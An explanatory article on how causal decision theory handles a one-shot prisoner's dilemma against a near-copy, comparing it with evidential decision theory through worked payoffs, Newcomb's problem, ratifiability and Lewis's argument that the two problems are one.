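# Causal decision theory in the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

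## What are the prisoner's dilemma, causal decision theory and a near-copy?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting (not cooperating), whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Suppose a selfish player faces a near-copy, someone so like her that they will almost certainly make the same choice. Both will very probably do well if she cooperates and badly if she defects. But her choice doesn't affect the other player's, so if she follows CDT, she defects. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault in the theory or the right choice in an unlucky situation.

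### The game and its payoffs

In the traditional story, two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to confess. The version here instead uses dollar payoffs from a token-swapping game that Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes in Minding Our Way's *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. Each entry in the table gives the player's own payoff first and the other player's second.

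| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| **Player defects** | 300, 0 | 100, 100 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating costs the cooperator 100 and gives the other player 200. If both cooperate, each therefore ends up 100 richer than if both defect. The players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other in a later round.

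Each player cares only about her own money, which is harder to imagine when the other player is a copy. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* lists a common objection to the dilemma, that a real prisoner would care about her partner's sentence. The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the same worry about an atom-by-atom replica, since people may find it difficult to stay selfish towards someone who is literally themselves. With the sums above, a player who values the other's dollar at more than half of her own is better off cooperating even if she considers only what her act causes, because she gives up 100 and the other player's gain is worth more than 100 to her. Caring that much about the other player would make it a different game and remove the puzzle.

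### Expected utility and dominance

Causal decision theorists and their main rivals agree that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. Here, an outcome's utility equals its payoff in dollars. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results.

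The player doesn't need probabilities if one act dominates the other, which means that it does better in every possible state of the world and she has no influence over which state is actual. Defecting dominates cooperating in the table because it pays 300 instead of 200 against a cooperator and 100 instead of 0 against a defector, and the player has no influence over which of them she faces.

Without the condition about influence, the principle leads to absurd conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he should not study. He treats passing as fixed, but studying makes it more likely. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a numerical version. His student values passing at 5 if she has not studied and 1 if she has, and failing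 at −2 if she has not studied and −8 if she has. She prefers not studying whether she passes or fails. But her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not, so the expected utility of studying is 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Everyone can agree that the student should study, because studying causes her to pass and is also evidence that she will. People disagree when an act is evidence for a good state of the world but does not help cause it.

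According to CDT, such evidence should not count in favour of the act. In a version that David Lewis published in 1981, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the causal expected utility of an act A is

CEU(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

The sum runs over the states K that the act does not influence. P(K) is the agent's probability for K, and V(A and K) is the value to her of doing A when K holds. Strictly, each K is a full account of whether and how the things she cares about depend on what she does now. Two such accounts are enough for the dilemma. In the first, the other player cooperates, and she gets 200 by cooperating or 300 by defecting. In the second, the other player defects, and she gets 0 by cooperating or 100 by defecting. A does not appear in P(K), so she uses the same weights for every act.

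Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act on whose performance one would expect the best outcome. Its formula differs in the probability:

EEU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S)

Here S ranges over the possible states of the world, and P(S | A) is the conditional probability of S given A, which is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. An evidential decision theorist in effect asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had done A. The philosopher Melissa Fusco illustrates the difference with a watch in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. If someone who does not know how rich she is learns that she owns a Rolex, she has evidence that she is rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but buying one would make her poorer.

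Soares's own example is a reliable palm reader. Most people who get a good reading from her end up happy. A surgeon can alter a client's palm so that the reading comes out good, but this doesn't change the client's destiny. In the simple model in Minding Our Way, a good destiny is worth $100 and a bad one $10, each has a probability of one half, and surgery costs $10. With surgery the client gets $90 or nothing, an average of $45. Without it she gets $100 or $10, an average of $55, so she should not have the surgery. Anyone who pays for it because lucky people have lucky palms is mistaking a correlation for a way to control their destiny.

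As it stands, though, the example shows a mistake that an evidential decision theorist would not make. Someone who knows that surgery produced her lucky palm learns nothing about her destiny from it, so the probability of a good destiny given surgery is still one half, and EDT gives the same $45 and $55. The theories disagree only when the decision to have surgery is itself evidence about her destiny. Suppose a bold temperament leads people both to have the surgery and to do well in life, and the client does not know her own temperament. Suppose also that 80% of those who have surgery have a good destiny, against 20% of those who decline it. An evidential decision theorist now expects 0.8 × 90 = $72 with surgery and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = $28 without, so she has the surgery. A causal decision theorist who thinks a good destiny is as likely as not uses one half in both calculations, gets $45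 and $55 again, and declines the surgery.

### Causal graphs and interventions

Many authors formulate CDT using causal graphs, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the altered palm story, arrows run from temperament to surgery and from temperament to destiny, but none runs between surgery and destiny.

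A causal decision theorist evaluates an act by carrying out what Pearl calls an intervention. She removes the arrows that lead into the node for her own act, sets that node to the act in question, and recalculates the probabilities of everything downstream. All other variables keep the probabilities they had before. An evidential decision theorist treats the act as an observation instead. She leaves the arrows in place and updates her probabilities for temperament and, through temperament, for destiny.

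Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, draws the prisoner's dilemma with a node for common causes, which has one arrow to the player's decision and another to her opponent's. The common causes could be anything that makes two people decide alike, such as both having learned decision theory in college. When the player intervenes on her own decision, she cuts its arrow from the common causes, and the opponent's decision keeps its old probability. CDT does not require such a drawing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), whose *Functional Decision Theory* proposes a rival theory under which copies cooperate, point out that any version of CDT will give the same advice so long as it treats the same things as causally independent of the act.

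### Newcomb's problem

Much of the argument about CDT concerns Newcomb's problem, which has only one chooser. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this.

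Taking both boxes dominates, since it brings an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, so CDT recommends it. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because the conditional probabilities favour it. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time, so the agent's expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given that she takes one box, and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 given that she takes both. Robert Stalnaker defended the causal side early on, in a 1972 letter to Lewis printed as Stalnaker (1980). He argued that someone who leaves with only the small sum has no reason to wish she had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds for a bet on her success but not the facts. Schwarz notes in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that philosophers have debated the problem for over fifty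 years with no consensus in sight.

### Copies, near-copies and strangers

A copy is a second player who runs the same decision procedure on the same information and so makes the same choice. The clearest case is a deterministic computer program playing against another run of itself. A copy need not be made of the same material as the original. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) says that a replica of a person could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model or a pattern of bits in a computer, as long as it matches the person in everything relevant to the decision.

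Exact copies can easily diverge. Even a perfect duplicate of a human player would wake up in a different room and see different things, so Soares suggests that readers who object to his cloning story imagine a program that cannot tell the rooms apart. Chance can also make the players differ. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two pocket calculators working on the same sum. A cosmic ray might change one calculator's answer, but anyone who reads the first display can still be fairly sure of the second.

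A near-copy is a second player who is very likely, but not certain, to make the same choice as the first. A twin with the same upbringing and habits of thought might be one. The wiki entry *causal decision theory* mentions a language model that faces another instance of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Such models usually choose their words partly at random, so two instances given the same instructions can reach different decisions.

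Strangers who reason similarly resemble the player less closely than a near-copy does. Lewis remarks that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, though most likely not a very exact one. Two people may decide alike because both are rational, or because both are prone to the same mistakes. A stranger's choice may therefore still be somewhat more likely than a coin toss to match the player's. In terms of probability, a stranger differs from a near-copy only in degree, but unlike a copy, a stranger may reach the player's choice by different reasoning.

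### Two probabilities, p and q

The match probability, q, is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the player. Given that she cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability q, and given that she defects, the other player defects with the same probability q. An exact copy has q = 1. In Schwarz's textbook, a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose whatever she chooses, so q = 0.8. Lewis lets the two conditional probabilities differ and uses their average, which is q when they are equal.

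The probability q must hold for each choice separately. Suppose that 95% of people defect and that the player has no special resemblance to the stranger she meets. The two will choose alike about 90% of the time, but only because most pairs consist of two defectors. If she cooperates, the chance of a match is only 5%. She therefore can't use the high rate of agreement to predict what the stranger will do if she cooperates, and Lewis's average is one half, no better than a coin toss. Fusco similarly argues that a predictor in Newcomb's problem who is usually right only because almost everyone takes both boxes is not reliable in the sense the problem needs.

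The fixed probability, p, is the probability that the other player cooperates, held constant while the player compares her own acts. In Lewis's formula, p is P(K), where K is the state in which the other player cooperates. Fusco states the rule for holding it constant: if the agent is certain that her act has no causal influence on a state, then supposing that she performs the act does not change the probability of that state.

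The value of q does not settle the value of p, because p also depends on what the player expects of herself. If c is her probability that she will cooperate, then

p = c × q + (1 − c) × (1 − q)

The first term covers the case in which both players cooperate, and the second covers the case in which she defects and the other player fails to match her. If a near-copy has q = 0.9, a player who thinks herself equally likely to cooperate or defect has p = 0.5. With the same q, p is 0.82 if she is 90% sure that she will cooperate and 0.18 if she is 90% sure that she will defect. With an exact copy, p equals c, so it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even though a match is certain. A causal decision theorist uses p as the probability that the other player cooperates, whichever act she is evaluating. An evidential decision theorist uses q when she evaluates cooperating and 1 − q when she evaluates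 defecting.

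## Why does causal decision theory defect however close the copy?

With p as the fixed probability that the other player cooperates, a causal decision theorist works out two expected payoffs for the token game:

Cooperating: 200 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 200p

Defecting: 300 × p + 100 × (1 − p) = 200p + 100

Defecting is ahead by exactly 100 for every value of p. She must have some expectation about the other player, as Minding Our Way points out, but none would change her choice.

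Defecting's lead is constant because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 100 whatever the other player does. In other prisoner's dilemmas the lead varies. *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper, 1986) mentions one in which the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 8p + 2. Defecting therefore always leads, by 5p + 2, which ranges from 2 if the other player is certain to defect to 7 if she is certain to cooperate.

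Few people are surprised by this when the other player is a stranger. It is harder to see why a player who knows she faces a near-copy should still use the same p in both lines.

### How the intervention removes the match probability

In the causal graph of the dilemma, arrows run from the players' shared origin to both their acts, but no arrow runs between the acts. Suppose the origin gave both players the same temperament, either cooperative or uncooperative. The player has not yet worked out which she has and thinks the two equally likely. She always acts on her temperament, and the near-copy acts on it 90% of the time, so the match probability q is 0.9.

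If she observed herself cooperating, she could reason back along the arrow from the origin to her act, conclude that the temperament is cooperative, and predict that the near-copy would cooperate with probability 0.9. An intervention removes that arrow, so when she sets her act to "cooperate", the cooperative temperament keeps its probability of one half. The near-copy then cooperates with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The sum is the same if she sets her act to "defect". So p is 0.5 in both lines, and she compares 100 with 200.

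An exact copy always acts on the shared temperament, so observing her own cooperation would make the player certain of the copy's. After an intervention, however, the copy still cooperates with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A closer copy only strengthens an inference that depends on the arrow that the intervention removes, so q does not appear in the causal calculation.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, apply the same method to two identical deterministic agents. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a probability p that the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects. They regard this as a mistake, because the agent imagines a mismatch that cannot occur. Lewis accepts that defecting is rational, however alike the two players are and however certain they are that they will decide alike, because each player's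 partner will either defect or not, whatever that player does.

Harper argues that it is invalid to cross the outcomes in which the players differ out of the table, even if the players are sure to match. Those outcomes would then have probability zero, and removing them would leave a comparison of 200 with 100, which favors cooperation. His argument depends on distinguishing the player's own uncertainty from objective chance.

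Suppose she considers two hypotheses about an exact copy, one that its chance of cooperating is 1 and the other that it is 0. If she assumes that she will cooperate, she becomes certain that the chance is 1, and if she assumes that she will defect, she becomes certain that it is 0. Her act is therefore excellent evidence about which hypothesis is true, but under either hypothesis, the copy's chance of cooperating is the same whether she cooperates or defects. She could exclude the outcomes in which the two act differently only under a hypothesis on which the chance varied with her act, and the players' causal independence rules that out.

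### The evidential calculation and its threshold

An evidential decision theorist leaves the arrows in place, so she uses q and 1 − q instead of p:

Cooperating: 200 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 200q

Defecting: 100 × q + 300 × (1 − q) = 300 − 200q

Cooperating is ahead once 400q exceeds 300, which means once q exceeds 0.75.

| Match probability q | Cooperating, by EDT | Defecting, by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
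| 0.75 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 120 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |

When q is 0.5, the player's choice is no evidence about the other player's, and defecting leads by 100 under EDT, as it does under CDT. When q is 0.9, cooperating leads by 60 under EDT. In reply to the objection that nobody meets a perfect copy, Soares and Fallenstein say they think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match the player's choice 90% of the time.

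The threshold of 0.75 depends on the payoffs. Game theorists usually write T for the "temptation" payoff of a lone defector, R for the "reward" for mutual cooperation, P for the "punishment" for mutual defection, and S for the "sucker's" payoff of a lone cooperator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the defining condition as T > R > P > S. (The capital P is a payoff here, not a probability.) In these terms, the two evidential values are:

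Cooperating: qR + (1 − q)S

Defecting: qP + (1 − q)T

Cooperating is ahead when q(R − P) > (1 − q)(T − S). Solving for q gives

q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

Here R − P is how much more a player gets from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and T − S is how much more a player gets from defecting alone than from cooperating alone. In the token game these are 100 and 300, so the threshold is 300/400 = 0.75.

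T is greater than R and S is less than P, so T − S is greater than R − P and the threshold is above one half. With Harper's payoffs of 10, 3, 2 and 0, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. An evidential decision theorist who faces a 90% near-copy in that game values cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 2.8, so she defects too.

The threshold for q, the probability that the copy chooses as you do, can also be very low. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two cooperators each get $1,000,000 and two defectors each get $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The threshold is then 1,001,000/(1,001,000 + 999,000) = 0.5005, which Lewis also gives when he argues that even a poor replica is enough to make the two theories disagree. If q is 0.9, EDT values cooperating at $900,000 and defecting at $101,000. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates,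 CDT values cooperating at $1,000,000p and defecting at $1,000,000p + $1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist would defect even against an exact copy.

### The player knows that she faces a copy

A causal decision theorist can be certain that the copy resembles her and can use the resemblance to predict what will happen, but she does not treat it as a reason to choose one act over the other.

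Her prediction p depends on c, her probability that she will cooperate, so it changes as she works out what she will do. The table shows how her two expected payoffs change with c when q is 0.9.

| c | p | Cooperating, by CDT | Defecting, by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 164 | 264 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 36 | 136 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 120 |

A causal decision theorist sees that defecting is better, so she comes to expect that she will defect. She then expects the near-copy to defect as well, and p, her probability that it cooperates, falls towards 0.1. Against an exact copy, p falls to zero, so cooperating has an expected value of 0 and defecting has an expected value of 100. Both values drop as she deliberates, but defecting stays ahead by 100.

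Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who can follow her argument for taking both boxes, including her, can see that she will take both, so she should assign a probability close to zero to taking only one.

Once a player with q = 0.9 is sure that she will defect, she expects to earn 120, which is also the value of defecting under EDT. The theories differ over the value of cooperating. It is 20 under CDT, because the near-copy will probably defect, and 180 under EDT, because a player who cooperates has probably met a cooperator.

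### Why the choice is stable

Her beliefs about the other player depend on what she expects of herself, so her reasons might in principle shift as she deliberates. This happens to causal decision theorists in some problems, the best known of which is Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes the story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says he is coming for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

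To make this a decision problem, suppose that Death goes to the city named in his appointment book, and that the entry is based on a reliable prediction of where the man will be. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the prediction is perfect, survival is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000. If the man is 90% sure that he will stay in Damascus, he is also 90% sure that Death will be there. By CDT, staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so he should flee. But if he becomes 90% sure that he will flee, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000, so he should stay.

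Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks better. The two are equally good only when his probability of staying is 50.05%. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he ends up in this state of indecision if he follows the procedure that Joyce endorses in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012). The number looks like the 0.5005 above because both problems set $1,000 against $1,000,000, but here it is the man's probability for his own act, not a match probability.

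A copy in the prisoner's dilemma can be as reliable as Death's book, but the two cases have different payoffs. The man wants to avoid Death, so evidence that he will go to one city gives him a reason to prefer the other. A player who expects to defect has evidence that the copy will too, and she still does better by defecting if it does.

Some causal decision theorists hold that a rational choice must be stable in this sense. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed such a condition, which he called ratifiability, and Harper gives it a causal form. An act is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher causal expected utility on the assumption that the agent will perform that act. With q = 0.9, if the player assumes that she will defect, p is 0.1. Defecting is then worth 120 and cooperating 20, so defecting is ratifiable. If she assumes that she will cooperate, p is 0.9. Cooperating is then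 worth 180 and defecting 280, so cooperating is not ratifiable. With an exact copy, defecting is worth 100 and cooperating 0 if she assumes that she will defect, and defecting is worth 300 and cooperating 200 if she assumes that she will cooperate.

Harper's rule is to choose, from among the ratifiable options, one with the highest causal expected utility. In Death in Damascus neither city is ratifiable, and he recommends a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice to a chance device with suitable odds. Mixing does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates with probability c expects 100c less than she would get by defecting outright, so she should set c to zero.

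The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that unfolds step by step. At each step, the agent works out the average expected utility of her acts, weighted by how likely she currently thinks she is to perform each one. She then becomes more confident that she will perform the acts that do better than this average. In one of Skyrms's rules, which Harper reports, the new probability of an act A is

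(k × old probability of A + G(A)) / (k + the sum of G over all acts)

G(A) is the amount by which A beats the average, or zero if it doesn't, and k measures the agent's caution. In the token game, defecting beats the average by 100c and cooperating never beats it, so the probability of cooperating moves from c to kc/(k + 100c). If k is 100 and c starts at 1/2, it falls to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5, and continues towards zero. The match probability isn't in the formula, so the agent's confidence that she will defect grows just as quickly against a copy as against a stranger. Armendt notes that deliberation in Newcomb's problem can likewise settle on taking both boxes, because the agent's growing confidence that she will take both gives her no reason to prefer anything else.

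Armendt reports that Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both require rational deliberation to seek the good in Skyrms's sense, meaning that an agent becomes more confident that she will choose an act if and only if it looks better than the current average. Joyce, unlike Arntzenius, thinks an agent can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret. This disagreement does not affect the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects and learns that the copy defected has no cause for regret by causal standards, because she got 100 and thinks cooperating would have got her nothing.

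Joyce adds that an agent should act on her expected utilities only when her beliefs reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence from her own inclinations. His main example is Murder Lesion, adapted from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. In her country, 20% of people have a brain lesion that makes them much more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. Shooters without the lesion always hit.

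At first she gives herself a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. If she were certain she would shoot, she would have to use that figure instead, and shooting would be worth about −17. Joyce concludes that it would be wrong to shoot based on the first calculation. He then changes the payoffs so that missing is worth 1. Shooting is now better than not shooting however likely she is to have the lesion, so it no longer matters whether she acts on her first calculation or keeps thinking.

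In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting will be better by 100 however long a causal decision theorist considers what her inclinations reveal about the copy. Versions of causal decision theory that require a stable choice therefore recommend defecting, just as the plain version does.

### Agreement with game theory

The standard solutions in game theory also exclude cooperation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. Cooperating is never a best reply here, because it is dominated. A mixed strategy that sometimes cooperates isn't a best reply either, since the player would do better by moving that probability to defection. The only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is therefore for both players to defect.

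This might seem to be because the players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently, whereas copies do not. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a broader concept, the correlated equilibrium, which allows the players' choices to be correlated. In a simple version, a referee selects a pair of acts at random and privately tells each player which act to perform. The arrangement is an equilibrium if each player does best by obeying, given what she can infer from her instruction about the other player's and assuming that the other player obeys.

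Suppose the referee tosses a coin and tells both players to cooperate if it lands heads and to defect if it lands tails. If both players obey, their acts always match, like those of exact copies. But a player who hears "cooperate" knows that the other player has heard the same. If the other player obeys, she gets 200 by obeying and 300 by defecting, so she defects. More generally, if she hears "cooperate" and thinks that the other player will cooperate with probability x, obeying is worth 200x and defecting is worth 200x + 100. So no correlated equilibrium includes an instruction to cooperate.

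This agreement gives CDT little independent support. To test whether a player would gain by disobeying, game theorists hold the other player's act fixed, as causal decision theorists do. Someone who rejects that step in one theory can reject it in the other. Harper observes that games in their standard form have causal independence built in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the prisoner's dilemma, seem to have been interested in it as a counterexample to the claim that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

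Game theorists usually assume that each player will make a best reply to whatever the other does. Harper points out that on this assumption EDT recommends defecting as well. A player who expects a best reply expects the other player to defect whether she cooperates or defects, so in the token game she compares 0 for cooperating with 100 for defecting. A copy does not fit this assumption, because it will cooperate if the player does, even though its best reply would be to defect.

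## Is playing against a copy the same problem as Newcomb's?

A near-copy resembles the predictor in Newcomb's problem because what each of them does will very probably match what the agent does, although the agent has no influence over it. Several philosophers had noticed that the two problems are related, since both involve a disputed appeal to dominance. In 1979 Lewis went further and argued that they are one problem when considered as puzzles about rationality, and that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player.

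### Lewis's argument

Lewis first restates the dilemma with payoffs like Newcomb's. Each prisoner can take a transparent box that holds $1,000. A prisoner who leaves it gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner then receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. Lewis calls taking the thousand "ratting", partly because he considers it rational. The sums can also stand for prison terms if each prisoner faces a long sentence followed by a short one, and escaping the long one costs $1,000,000 and the short one $1,000.

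Three statements then describe each prisoner's position:

1. She can take or leave $1,000.
2. She may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She will receive the million if and only if the other player leaves the other thousand.

The first two statements are also true of the agent in Newcomb's problem. The third statement, in her case, is that she will receive the million if and only if the predictor predicts that she will leave the thousand. Lewis turns this statement into the prisoner's version by removing details that make no difference to the choice.

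Lewis first argues that the prediction could come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. In the usual story the predictor has already filled the opaque box, which makes it clear that the agent cannot change its contents. Lewis notes that people already use the word "predict" more loosely when they say that a new theory "predicts" something scientists had observed before. Wolpert and Benford (2013) likewise argue that the paradox stays the same if an algorithm makes its "prediction" after the agent has chosen.

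Nobody has to make a prediction, either. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome could justify one. For example, a computer could send a pulse to a machine that puts the money in the box, without anyone forming a belief about the agent.

Simulation is such a process. To find out whether someone will take the thousand, an experimenter could build a replica of her, put it in the same situation and watch. The replica's decision is an equally good guide to hers whether or not anyone watches, so the million could depend on whether her replica leaves its thousand. The other prisoner is in the same situation and can serve as the replica. This gives the third statement about the dilemma and completes the argument. The argument works equally well with the roles reversed, where her choice is the process that predicts the other prisoner's.

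The token game has the same structure, with 100 in place of the thousand and 200 in place of the million.

| Newcomb's problem | Lewis's dilemma | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in the transparent box | $1,000 to take or leave | 100 gained by defecting |
| $1,000,000 in the opaque box | $1,000,000 if the other player leaves the thousand | 200 if the other player cooperates |
| Taking one box | Leaving the thousand | Cooperating |
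| Taking both boxes | Taking the thousand | Defecting |

Some prisoner's dilemmas match Newcomb's problem less closely. With Harper's payoffs, defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector, so no single sum corresponds to the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, defends Lewis and holds that the players' ranking of the outcomes is what matters. On that reading, Harper's game is also a Newcomb problem.

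Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree even when the replica is a poor one. They disagree once the probability q that the replica's choice matches the player's exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the small sum divided by the large one. Lewis's figure of 0.5005 comes from setting r = 0.001.

Lewis thinks it is rational to defect even against an exact copy, and to take both boxes however reliable the predictor is. In 1981 he defended taking both boxes against the complaint that people who do so end up poorer. He says that people who take one box because the predictor is reliable hold the same opinion as people who cooperate because the players are alike. The same is true of people who take both boxes and people who defect.

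### What depends on the answer

If Lewis is right, arguments about one problem also apply to the other. Stalnaker's defence of taking both boxes, for example, would also defend a player who defects and finds that her near-copy has defected. Anyone who thinks the near-copy case refutes CDT would have to say the same about Newcomb's problem. A philosopher who takes both boxes but cooperates with a near-copy would need to find a difference between the cases that bears on the choice.

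The answer also affects how seriously to take Newcomb's problem. Some philosophers dismiss it as artificial, rare or even impossible; Badici cites J. L. Mackie and José Luis Bermúdez. Lewis replies that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". Badici concludes that if the problems are the same, situations that support CDT are also common, though opponents of CDT could say instead that situations in which it goes wrong are common. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* counts dealing with someone very similar to oneself as Newcomblike, and suggests elections as perhaps the most realistic example, because a large electorate probably includes some people who resemble any given voter.

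But the theories don't have to disagree about a common dilemma. Suppose a stranger's choice will match the player's with probability 0.55, whichever she makes. EDT then recommends cooperating only if r is below 0.1, meaning the other player's cooperation must be worth more than ten times what she gives up by cooperating. Lewis's threshold is low because his sums are very unequal. Badici gives an example in which the opaque box may hold $1,100 instead of $1,000,000. EDT then recommends taking only that box if the predictor's reliability exceeds 0.9545, so an agent facing a predictor who is right 90% of the time would take both boxes under either theory.

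Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, raises a different doubt about how common these problems are. He points out that everyday dilemmas are usually repeated, often with the same partner, as when countries decide whether to put up trade barriers or two competing manufacturers set their prices. He adds that if a Newcomb problem is repeated and the predictor does a little better than chance, an agent who always leaves the thousand will end up better off than one who always takes it. He concludes that we should be slow to defect in everyday dilemmas.

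Repetition does change the problem if cooperating today makes the other player more likely to cooperate tomorrow, because CDT takes that causal effect into account. If today's choice has no effect on later predictions, repetition changes nothing for a causal decision theorist. In each round she would have $1,000 more by taking the thousand, and the advantage Woodward describes is the one EDT already finds in a single round, multiplied by the number of rounds. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri 2005) accepts Lewis's comparison and recommends taking both boxes if the problem arises once, but one box if it is repeated indefinitely. Woodward's examples therefore weaken Lewis's claim that one-shot dilemmas are common, but not his claim about a single game against a near-copy.

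### Sobel and the reason for the match

Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1985 that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems. As Badici explains, Sobel concentrated on cases of near-certainty. In a near-certain prisoner's dilemma, the player is almost sure that both players will choose alike. A near-certain Newcomb problem requires more. On the assumption that she takes one box, the agent must be almost sure that the predictor expected one, and on the assumption that she takes both, almost sure that the predictor expected both.

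Suppose a player is almost sure that she will defect and, for unrelated reasons, almost sure that a stranger will too. She is in a near-certain prisoner's dilemma but not a near-certain Newcomb problem. Her case isn't puzzling, because her choice is no evidence about the stranger's, as in a population where nearly everyone defects, and so EDT and CDT both recommend defecting.

Badici accepts that there are such cases but denies that they refute Lewis. He says that reasoning as the player does is what makes someone a reliable replica. A player can be confident that someone will make the same choice without having reason to think that the two of them reason alike.

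Lewis also allowed for players too unlike each other for the theories to disagree. He called this case a "non-problem" but thought it might still count as a version of Newcomb's problem. That seems too generous when one player's choice is no evidence about the other's, because Lewis's description requires that the choice could justify a prediction. Sobel is right that some prisoner's dilemmas are not versions of Newcomb's problem.

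A prisoner's dilemma against a known near-copy is a Newcomb problem. If the player learns that the near-copy has a 0.9 probability of choosing as she does, she knows that it will probably cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Sobel counted a dilemma between psychological twins as a Newcomb problem.

### Bermúdez on what the player must believe

Badici sets out a stronger objection that Bermúdez made in 2013. Lewis needs the other player's choice to serve as a prediction of the player's own. Bermúdez argues that it can do so only if the two are similar enough to simulate each other and the player is highly confident that they are, because an agent's beliefs are part of her decision problem. But a player that confident can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and in a genuine prisoner's dilemma the player takes all four outcomes seriously. So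 the belief that turns the game into a Newcomb problem would stop it from being a prisoner's dilemma.

In *There are replicas and replicas*, Céspedes (2013) replied that this argument is unsound and that Lewis was right. The title is a sentence from the passage where Lewis says that replicas differ in kind and reliability.

Badici also relies on the fact that replicas can be unreliable. Lewis's argument requires only that the other player's choice could justify some prediction, even a weak one. Both players know they are rational and in symmetrical positions, so each can treat the other's choice as some evidence about her own without being highly confident that they will match.

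A player facing a near-copy can satisfy both descriptions. With q at 0.9 in the token game, there is a 10% chance of a mismatch whichever act she chooses, which is too high to ignore. The possibility of defecting against a cooperator contributes 30 of the 120 in EDT's expected value for defecting. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with four serious possibilities. It is also a Newcomb problem with a fairly reliable predictor, because EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting. The same is true for any q above 0.75 that still leaves a real chance of a mismatch.

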